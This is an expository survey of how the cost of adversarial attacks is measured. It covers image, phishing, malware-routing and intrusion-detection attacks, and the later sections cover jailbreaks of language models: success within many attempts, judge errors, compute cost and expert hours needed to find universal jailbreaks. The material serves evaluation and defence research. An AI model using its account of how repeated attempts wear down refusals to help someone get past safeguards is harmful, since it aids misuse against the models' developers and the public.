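Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker needs a change that people cannot detect, though they allowed that a convincing case might emerge. A subtle change often helps an attacker, because it makes the attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who can't manage one can usually make a visible change or start from a different input. Well over fifty recent papers on defences had still assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may make only small-norm changes to it.

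### The stop sign and the cheapest attack

Researchers often motivate work on defences with the example of a stop sign that someone has altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A subtle alteration takes expertise, has to work at different distances and in different light, and may fail on the model in the car.

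An attacker who cares only about the result will choose the cheapest method that works. If M is the set of methods that achieve the goal and c_s is the cost of method s, the cost of attacking the system is

$$C=\min_{s\in M} c_s$$

Suppose subtly altering a sign costs $500 in time and equipment, and knocking it over costs $5. If a new classifier raises the cost of the subtle alteration to $5,000, C, the cost of the cheapest attack, is still $5. Perturbation size also ranks the two attacks in the wrong order, because a fallen sign changes the camera's picture far more than a faint pattern does.

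An attacker who wants a lasting effect might put in the extra effort to alter a sign subtly, because a fallen sign warns human drivers and brings a repair crew. However, signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. The designers of a self-driving car have to handle those cases anyway, and the same safeguards would cover many misread signs.

An imperceptible change would defeat the purpose of some proposed attacks. One paper describes a hypothetical attack in which a machine reads a cheque as a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank clerk who checks the picture would see the true amount and reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery may work better.

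Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading MNIST defence of the time against an attacker who may change a digit in any way that leaves it legible. The defence was robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could also cause errors by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, and needed a median of six queries to find one. A query count from a norm-bounded test can therefore greatly overstate how many queries an attacker needs without the norm limit.

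Some attackers need no perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Defending a model against perturbations can make it slightly less secure against this attack. Going by RobustBench's CIFAR-10 accuracies, an attacker would have to submit about 16 random pictures on average to get an error from the top defended model, compared with about 19 for the ordinary network.

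Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissents in a separate passage. He argues that the total number of errors often matters less for security than whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. On this view, a small perturbation that works every time can be a more serious weakness than a slightly higher error rate. Both sides agree that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear, which neither perturbation size nor query count measures.

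### Evidence from phishing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of adversarial examples in practice. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and found no evidence that any incident stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 alone, roughly 9,000 samples fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that human experts had to judge them.

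The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found techniques that had been known for decades but could still evade a modern detector. The project website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. Simple tactics can work because they remove what a detector relies on. For example, a detector that identifies the imitated brand by its logo can't do so if the page leaves the logo out. Removing the logo may change thousands of pixels, but it takes a few minutes and doesn't require running a model.

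This evidence can't establish that sophisticated attacks are rare. Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each page is phishing and sends experts only the pages between 40% and 60%. An optimised page that scores 3% gets through without anyone looking at it. The 9,000 samples therefore over-represent attackers who only partly fooled the detector. The incident database likewise contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. One company's data for one month may also be unusual. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the limitation, and in their presentation they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

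They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the team in third place used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. By query count, the winner's attack was about half as expensive, but it may have taken far more work. (The submission dates don't reveal how many hours either team spent.)

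Researchers rarely measure this human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses but not the attacker's labour.

More recent evidence from phishing also involves attacks that a perturbation norm cannot describe. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes a system for detecting phishing campaigns that hide their content. If a scanner never receives the fraudulent page, the attacker does not need to fool a classifier. PhishLumos instead looks for web addresses that share infrastructure.

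Its developers tested it on 103 real campaigns with 6,020 addresses. It detected a median of 100% of a campaign's addresses, and the median detection came eight days before experts verified the campaign. In a six-month field study that started from 600 difficult addresses, its rules found another 192,407. At least one engine in a multi-engine scanning service later flagged 92% of these. A flag from a single engine is fairly weak confirmation, so some of these addresses may have been harmless. The system performs poorly when attackers use new infrastructure each time. The relevant measure of difficulty for an attacker is then the money and effort needed to set up new sites, which may have little to do with pixels or queries.

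### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could do with their systems. A white-box attack on the finished model was possible for 4.1% of respondents' systems, while an attack that did not require access to the model's internals was possible for 34.6%.

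The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the training data, the inputs, the model or its outputs, and 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders without showing them the outputs. An attacker can still try a transfer attack on a system that accepts inputs but hides its outputs, but can't learn from the results.

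Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the smallest number that 11 published black-box attacks had needed:

| Queries | Share of respondents allowing this many | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
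| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks took 100 to 1,000 queries. Few companies set a query limit in that range, and most either restricted access heavily or left it unlimited.

The table can be used to estimate how many more systems attackers could reach with fewer queries. An attack that needs 100,000 queries is feasible against about 17% of the respondents' systems. Reducing it to 1,000 queries raises the share to 24%, and reducing it to 100 raises it to 29%. An attack that needs only one query could reach 44%. Going from 100 queries to one adds the most systems, although it removes the fewest queries. These figures are upper estimates for attacks that depend on the model's answers, since some systems accept queries without returning outputs.

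The survey has limitations. The researchers recruited people through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, and 70 of the 271 did not answer every question. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to today's language-model products. Respondents reported what they believed outsiders could do, which may differ from what a determined attacker could do.

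Even when a system accepts queries, its responses may reveal little. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and does not come immediately, so a spammer whose post later disappears may be unable to tell which layer removed it or what to change. An attacker therefore learns much less from a query to this system than from a query to an isolated classifier that returns a label at once.

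### Alleged attacks in the real world

Some published lists of attacks on AI systems make adversarial examples seem to be a common practical problem already. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reviewed eight prominent cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academic research, against the wishes of the system's owner and with malicious intent.

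Many of the cases did not meet this standard. In one, researchers printed a sticker to wear on a hat so that a face-recognition system would fail to identify the wearer, but a conspicuous sticker may attract the attention the wearer hoped to avoid. In another, an attack on a voice-recognition system appeared to need a room of known size and a fixed distance between the speaker and the microphone. A third attack targeted a commercial spam filter but left other parts of the product's detection system intact, and the people who found it reported it to the company.

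The clearest case of malicious evasion was a fraud against a government tax office in China. The thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic videos of a person) to pass a face-recognition check, then issued invoices under other people's names and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the fraud. Perturbation size doesn't usefully describe this attack, because the thieves wanted the system to recognize the stolen identity. A classifier that always matched human judgment might still have accepted a convincing fake.

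An attack on the antivirus product Cylance further supports research on robust models. Researchers found that malicious files could pass as harmless if attackers added text that the product associated with safe software. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few viable remedies. The number of added characters would have been a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since adding text to a file takes almost none.

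The review illustrates different kinds of attack but doesn't show how common each is. It left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as users teaching Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist messages. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the evidence suggests that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so the excluded cases may be more typical than the included ones.

Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

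$$pA=z$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, models defended against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 lost 7.6 points on average. With that loss, attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs for the robust model to do as well as the ordinary one. If they made up only 1%, an error caused by an attacker would have to do nearly nine times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is plausible for a bank, where one fraudulent transfer can cost far more than a mistaken refusal.

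The calculation favors robust models because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on ordinary inputs. But even RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model makes far more errors under attack. The calculation also treats p as fixed, although attacks may become more frequent once attackers learn that a system is easy to fool.

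Raff and colleagues recommend that governments, banks, and companies whose models are built into other firms' software take robustness most seriously. They also think robustness is needed more when attackers have stolen a model or can extract it from a product.

### A small change that mattered in Gmail

Gmail's malware detection provides evidence on the other side. Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail used a neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. A malicious file sent to the wrong scanner was more likely to get through. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Magika with Google's permission. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so a white-box attack was realistic.

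The team measured each attack by the number of bytes it changed (the ℓ0 norm). In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files, but some of those changes could have stopped a file from working. When the team required files in seven common formats to remain valid and keep their original function, reaching 90% took 13 bytes. The two tests used different sets of files, so the added requirement may explain only part of the increase. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,536 bytes that Magika inspected.

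Nasr and colleagues count the bytes changed in a malware file for two reasons. Evasion is generally easier when more of the file can change, so success with very few changes indicates that a model is fragile. The count also lets a defender compare possible remedies on the same scale. Malware authors can rewrite their files freely, so the researchers don't claim that a criminal cares whether an attack changes 13 bytes or 1,000.

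The comparison helped the team choose a defence for Gmail. They first considered training a private copy of the same network. Attacks prepared on one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, but attackers who trained many substitutes could regain most of their earlier success. The team also tried adversarial training. Training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time.

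The team then designed a defence that combines a secret key with a private model. An attacker with 512 substitute models succeeded against it only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. The defence added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

| | Bytes changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence, with the model's parameters | 13 | 90% |
| After the defence, without its parameters or key | 50 | 20% |

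Part of the improvement comes from withholding information from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with full access to the defended model or a very large number of queries. The defence is still consistent with the cryptographic principle that Carlini and colleagues recommend, because the method is public and only the key and the trained model are secret.

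The byte count also leaves out other work that a complete attack requires. The team got a malicious document through to a second account they controlled, but the document also had to pass Gmail's other checks. The changes needed to pass them could make the file less likely to open on a recipient's computer. The experiment shows that the weakness was exploitable but doesn't show whether criminals had exploited it. Nasr and colleagues say that very few gradient-based attacks on production systems are known.

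The Gmail case differs from the stop sign because fooling the network may have been easier than the alternatives. Misdirecting the file took a few bytes, whereas hiding malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious. The defence's stated aim was to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system. In the earlier formula, making this method harder can raise C until another method becomes the easiest.

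### Network intrusion detection

Organisations use network intrusion detection systems to watch their traffic and alert staff to attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026) that perturbation size and query count are both poorly suited to these systems.

Query count is a poor measure here because the alerts go to the defenders. An outsider normally sees neither the system's scores nor its labels, so sending more traffic reveals little about how to alter that traffic. The more practical methods don't rely on the target's output, so they have no meaningful query count. An attacker can alter traffic at random, which gives inconsistent results, or prepare a transfer attack on a model trained with similar data.

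Perturbation size fits badly because the detector doesn't classify raw traffic. It first calculates features, such as the size of the largest packet in a connection, and many of these features depend on one another. Suppose a connection has ten packets of 100 bytes each. If the attacker enlarges one packet to 300 bytes, three features change together:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest packet | 100 bytes | 300 bytes |
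| Total size | 1,000 bytes | 1,200 bytes |
| Average packet | 100 bytes | 120 bytes |

An attack that edits the features directly could raise the largest packet size to 300 and leave the total at 1,000 and the average at 100. Other packets would have to shrink, which might break the connection or the attack it carries. A norm-bounded search can also produce combinations that no traffic could have, such as an average packet size larger than the maximum. The attacker must find real traffic that produces the desired features once the detector has processed it and still carries out the attack.

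Operators also retrain their detectors on recent data as network traffic shifts. elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments indicate that continual retraining can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial training. A perturbation that fools the current model may therefore fail after retraining, and a minimum adversarial distance describes only the version of the detector on which it was measured.

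elShehaby and Matrawy nevertheless used perturbation budgets in a later study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection. Shallower networks were harder to fool on average, and adding features beyond 30 made attacks more successful. A simple network with few features outperformed deeper, adversarially trained ones. The budget was useful here for comparing designs under the same test, as the byte count was for Gmail.

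Such a budget is harder to translate into traffic. The researchers rescaled the numerical features so that one unit equals one standard deviation. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore lets the attacker move every numerical feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation at once, however hard each is to change. Other features record categories, such as whether a connection uses a particular protocol, and can only be 0 or 1, so changing one by 0.1 doesn't correspond to any real connection.

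elShehaby and Matrawy call their white-box threat model intentionally generous to the attacker, and reason that a design which survives it should do even better in practice. That follows for an attacker who knows less but makes the same changes. It doesn't follow for one who makes larger changes. Someone who doubles the number of packets in a connection may go far beyond a small budget, and the traffic may still do its harm.

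## Measurements of repeated attempts against language models

An image can change too slightly to see, but text changes by at least a character and often by a whole word. Replacing one of the five words in "The food was never cold" gives "The food was always cold", which turns praise into a complaint. "Every dish reached us hot" means roughly the same as the original but shares no words with it. Measured by the share of words replaced, the reversal is a 20% change and the paraphrase is a 100% change.

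Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore combine several rules. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) compared attacks that replace words only with entries from a list of synonyms. Most of the attacks also require the new word to be the same part of speech as the original. Some require a similarity score of at least 0.84 from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Among attacks that follow the same rules, researchers rate those that replace a smaller share of the words as better.

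All of these rules can miss changes in meaning. "Cool" and "cold" are both adjectives and can pass as synonyms, but swapping them in a film review changes the reviewer's opinion. An attacker may also be able to fool the encoder, as with LPIPS, a learned measure of the distance between images.

The rules also affect how strong an attack seems. A sentence of 20 words with ten allowed synonyms for each has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, and a longer synonym list or a lower similarity threshold adds more. Maheshwary and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that researchers often changed these rules while claiming to compare search methods, so a higher success rate could come from a better search or from looser rules. When Maheshwary and colleagues tested their own method under each competitor's rules, it needed 75% fewer queries on average and lost less than 2% in success rate.

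### Attacks with no original text

Measures of this kind suit an attacker who has a particular text to get past a classifier. Much recent research concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse. Any prompt that produces the answer will do, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to a particular wording. Benchmarks start from written requests, but these only specify what the attacker wants.

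Researchers measure the cost of an attack mainly in attempts, money or time. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests on a list for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when it is tried again. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

### Success within N attempts

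The share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is written ASR@N. Plotted against N, it is the counterpart of the robustness curve for perturbation size. If request i succeeds with probability θᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θᵢ)^N. Over K requests, the expected result is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-\theta_i)^N$$

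The outcome depends on how much the success rates vary between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution. It covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with an average of α/(α + β). Averaging over it gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

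where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The approximation holds for large N.

Suppose the safeguards of two models each fail on 10% of single attempts. The success rates follow Beta(1, 9) for the first model and Beta(0.2, 1.8) for the second. For the first model the formula simplifies to 1 − 9/(9 + N), which is about 92% after 100 attempts. The table also includes a third model, on which every request has a success rate of exactly 10%:

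| | All at 10% | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Success within 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 92% | 57% |
| Attempts needed to reach 90% | 22 | 81 | about 140,000 |
| Requests with a success rate below 0.1% | none | 0.9% | 29% |

The last row explains the differences. On the Beta(0.2, 1.8) model, some requests succeed easily, but 29% succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. The attacker must get answers to most of those to reach 90%.

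The exponent α determines how quickly the share of unanswered requests falls as the number of attempts grows. Ten times as many attempts cut that share to about a tenth of its previous value if α is 1, but only to 63% of it if α is 0.2. Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but under their formula a small α makes it grow slowly.

They propose reporting Budget@τ, the number of attempts at which ASR@N reaches a chosen level τ. Solving the approximation for N gives

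$$N_\tau\approx\left(\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{(1-\tau)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For Beta(0.2, 1.8), Budget@90% is (1.074/0.1)⁵, or about 140,000. Because the exponent is 1/α, the result is very sensitive to α when α is small. Beta(0.25, 2.25) also has an average of 10%, but its Budget@90% is only about 19,000.

Budget@τ assumes that the attacker wants answers to nearly every request on the list. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a request at random for each attempt and accepts any harmful answer. For this attacker, the variation between requests makes no difference, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success against each of the three models.

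Developers often publish only a single percentage for each model. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If every request had the same success rate and every failure to refuse counted as a success, an attacker would need 26 attempts against Astra, compared with 5 against Sol, for a 90% chance of at least one success. The true difference could be far larger, because the percentages don't show how much the success rate varies between requests.

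### How accurate the predictions are

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used three attack programs, two automatic judges and two target models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They collected 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations, then used a random sample of 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts.

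The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

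The largest error was six points, and nine of the 12 predictions were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine combinations, marginally in one and poorly in two.

The experiments also confirm that comparing attacks by their success rates on a single attempt can rank them wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a higher success rate than another on a single attempt, but the second had overtaken it by the 15th. Within 1,000 attempts, the first attack succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%. According to the fitted distributions, the second needs about 900 attempts to reach 90%, and the first needs hundreds of thousands.

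The prediction of 140,000 attempts is far less certain than the average error suggests. Feng and colleagues checked Budget@95% in three cases, predicting 466, 382 and 197 attempts when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They had already observed 200 attempts per request, so these predictions barely went beyond the data, and nobody has checked a prediction of 140,000 this way.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the formula, finding that success does not follow a clean power of N. It proposes a log-normal distribution of success rates, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely small rates than a Beta distribution, so it predicts that reaching a high enough success level takes fewer attempts. Some requests may also never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension for this case.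 If 15% of requests can't succeed, ASR@N levels off at 85%, however many attempts are made.

### Errors in counting successes

Success rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's attack collected 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival collected only one. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

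Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers vary widely. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is approximate.

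The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. It correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 90% of the second's, but also wrongly flags 16% of the first system's harmless answers and 30% of the second's. The measured success rates are therefore 46% for the first system and 60% for the second.

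False alarms matter much more when attempts are repeated. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, then after 100 attempts it will have recorded at least one false success for 63% of the requests that the model never answered. Feng and colleagues used two judges, which put the success rate of one attack on the Llama model within 1,000 attempts at 98% and 88%. The researchers' small prediction errors show that they could predict a judge's verdicts, but not that the verdicts were right.

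A model can get a worse safety score for a harmless answer, even if the answer is correctly judged to comply with the request. One published list of "harmful" requests includes a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

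### What an attempt costs

Budget@τ is a limit on the attempts per request, and an attacker who stops at the first success makes far fewer on average. To reach 90% in the worked example, this attacker averages about 21 attempts per request against the first model and about 18,000 against the second. Most of the 18,000 come from the tenth of requests that never succeed. Services charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. If an attempt takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $2, the average cost per request is 4 cents for the first model and $36 for the second.

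Attempts also differ in how much computing they take. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimated the arithmetic operations behind three attacks, including those of the judge and any helper model. These are the results for one eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly available model:

| Attack | Success within 10 queries | Operations to reach 50% success |
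|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 52% | 521 trillion |
| Using a second language model | 75% | 80 trillion |
| Template-based | 67% | 41 trillion |

The attack with the second language model succeeds most often, but the template-based one reaches 50% with half the computing.

The amount of computation an attack needs is an imperfect measure of how well a model resists it. The gradient-based attack took 20 times as many operations on a model with seven billion parameters as on a related one with half a billion. Most of that increase comes from the larger model's size, because each pass through it takes about 14 times as many operations. The absolute amounts are also small. The gradient-based runs took one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor, which comes to at most five cents if the processor rents for $1 an hour.

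For an attacker who uses a hosted service, detection may matter more than computing. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for a success according to the number of extra calls K to the target model, out of a maximum of M:

$$\text{score}=1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{M}\right)^2$$

An immediate success scores 1, and a success that uses every allowed call scores 0.8. This discount lowered one attack's success rate on the model Zephyr from 60% to 48%. On all three models tested, that attack's discounted rate was exactly 80% of the original, so every success received the maximum penalty. The discounted rates therefore don't show how quickly the attack could have succeeded.

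The maximum also differs between attacks. A success after 20 extra calls loses 0.2 if the maximum is 20 but about 0.001 if it is 250, although a monitor has had the same number of chances to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng don't derive the factor of 0.2 from a measured detection rate. They also apply the discount to a gradient-based attack that needs the model's parameters. An attacker could prepare that attack on a private copy that no provider monitors.

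Providers can respond to failed attempts by closing the account, much as platforms do with flagged images, or by making the model more cautious. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Failed attempts may then lower the chance that later ones succeed. If so, formulas that assume independent attempts will overestimate the attacker's success, unless the attacker can prevent the provider from linking the attempts.

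### Expert hours

Counting attempts gives the same weight to a prompt that took a minute to write and one that took a specialist all day. The count can also fail to distinguish between models. In an early test by Britain's AI Safety Institute, all four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

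The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, now also reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. It has found one for every system it has tested, so its success rate across systems is 100%. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

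The time experts need varies greatly with the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An average over a mixed list of requests would hide this thirtyfold difference.

An attack can also look difficult when measured by attempts but easy when measured by expert hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the team's program sent thousands of automated prompts before the system gave a dangerous answer. Once the program existed, sending the prompts needed little human work.

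Attack time also has weaknesses as a measure. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, so the figure excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. The seven-hour attack produced a new jailbreak that an attacker could reuse. Over 1,000 requests, the seven hours would average about 25 seconds each, and if someone published the jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

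A measurement in hours can also go out of date quickly. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.
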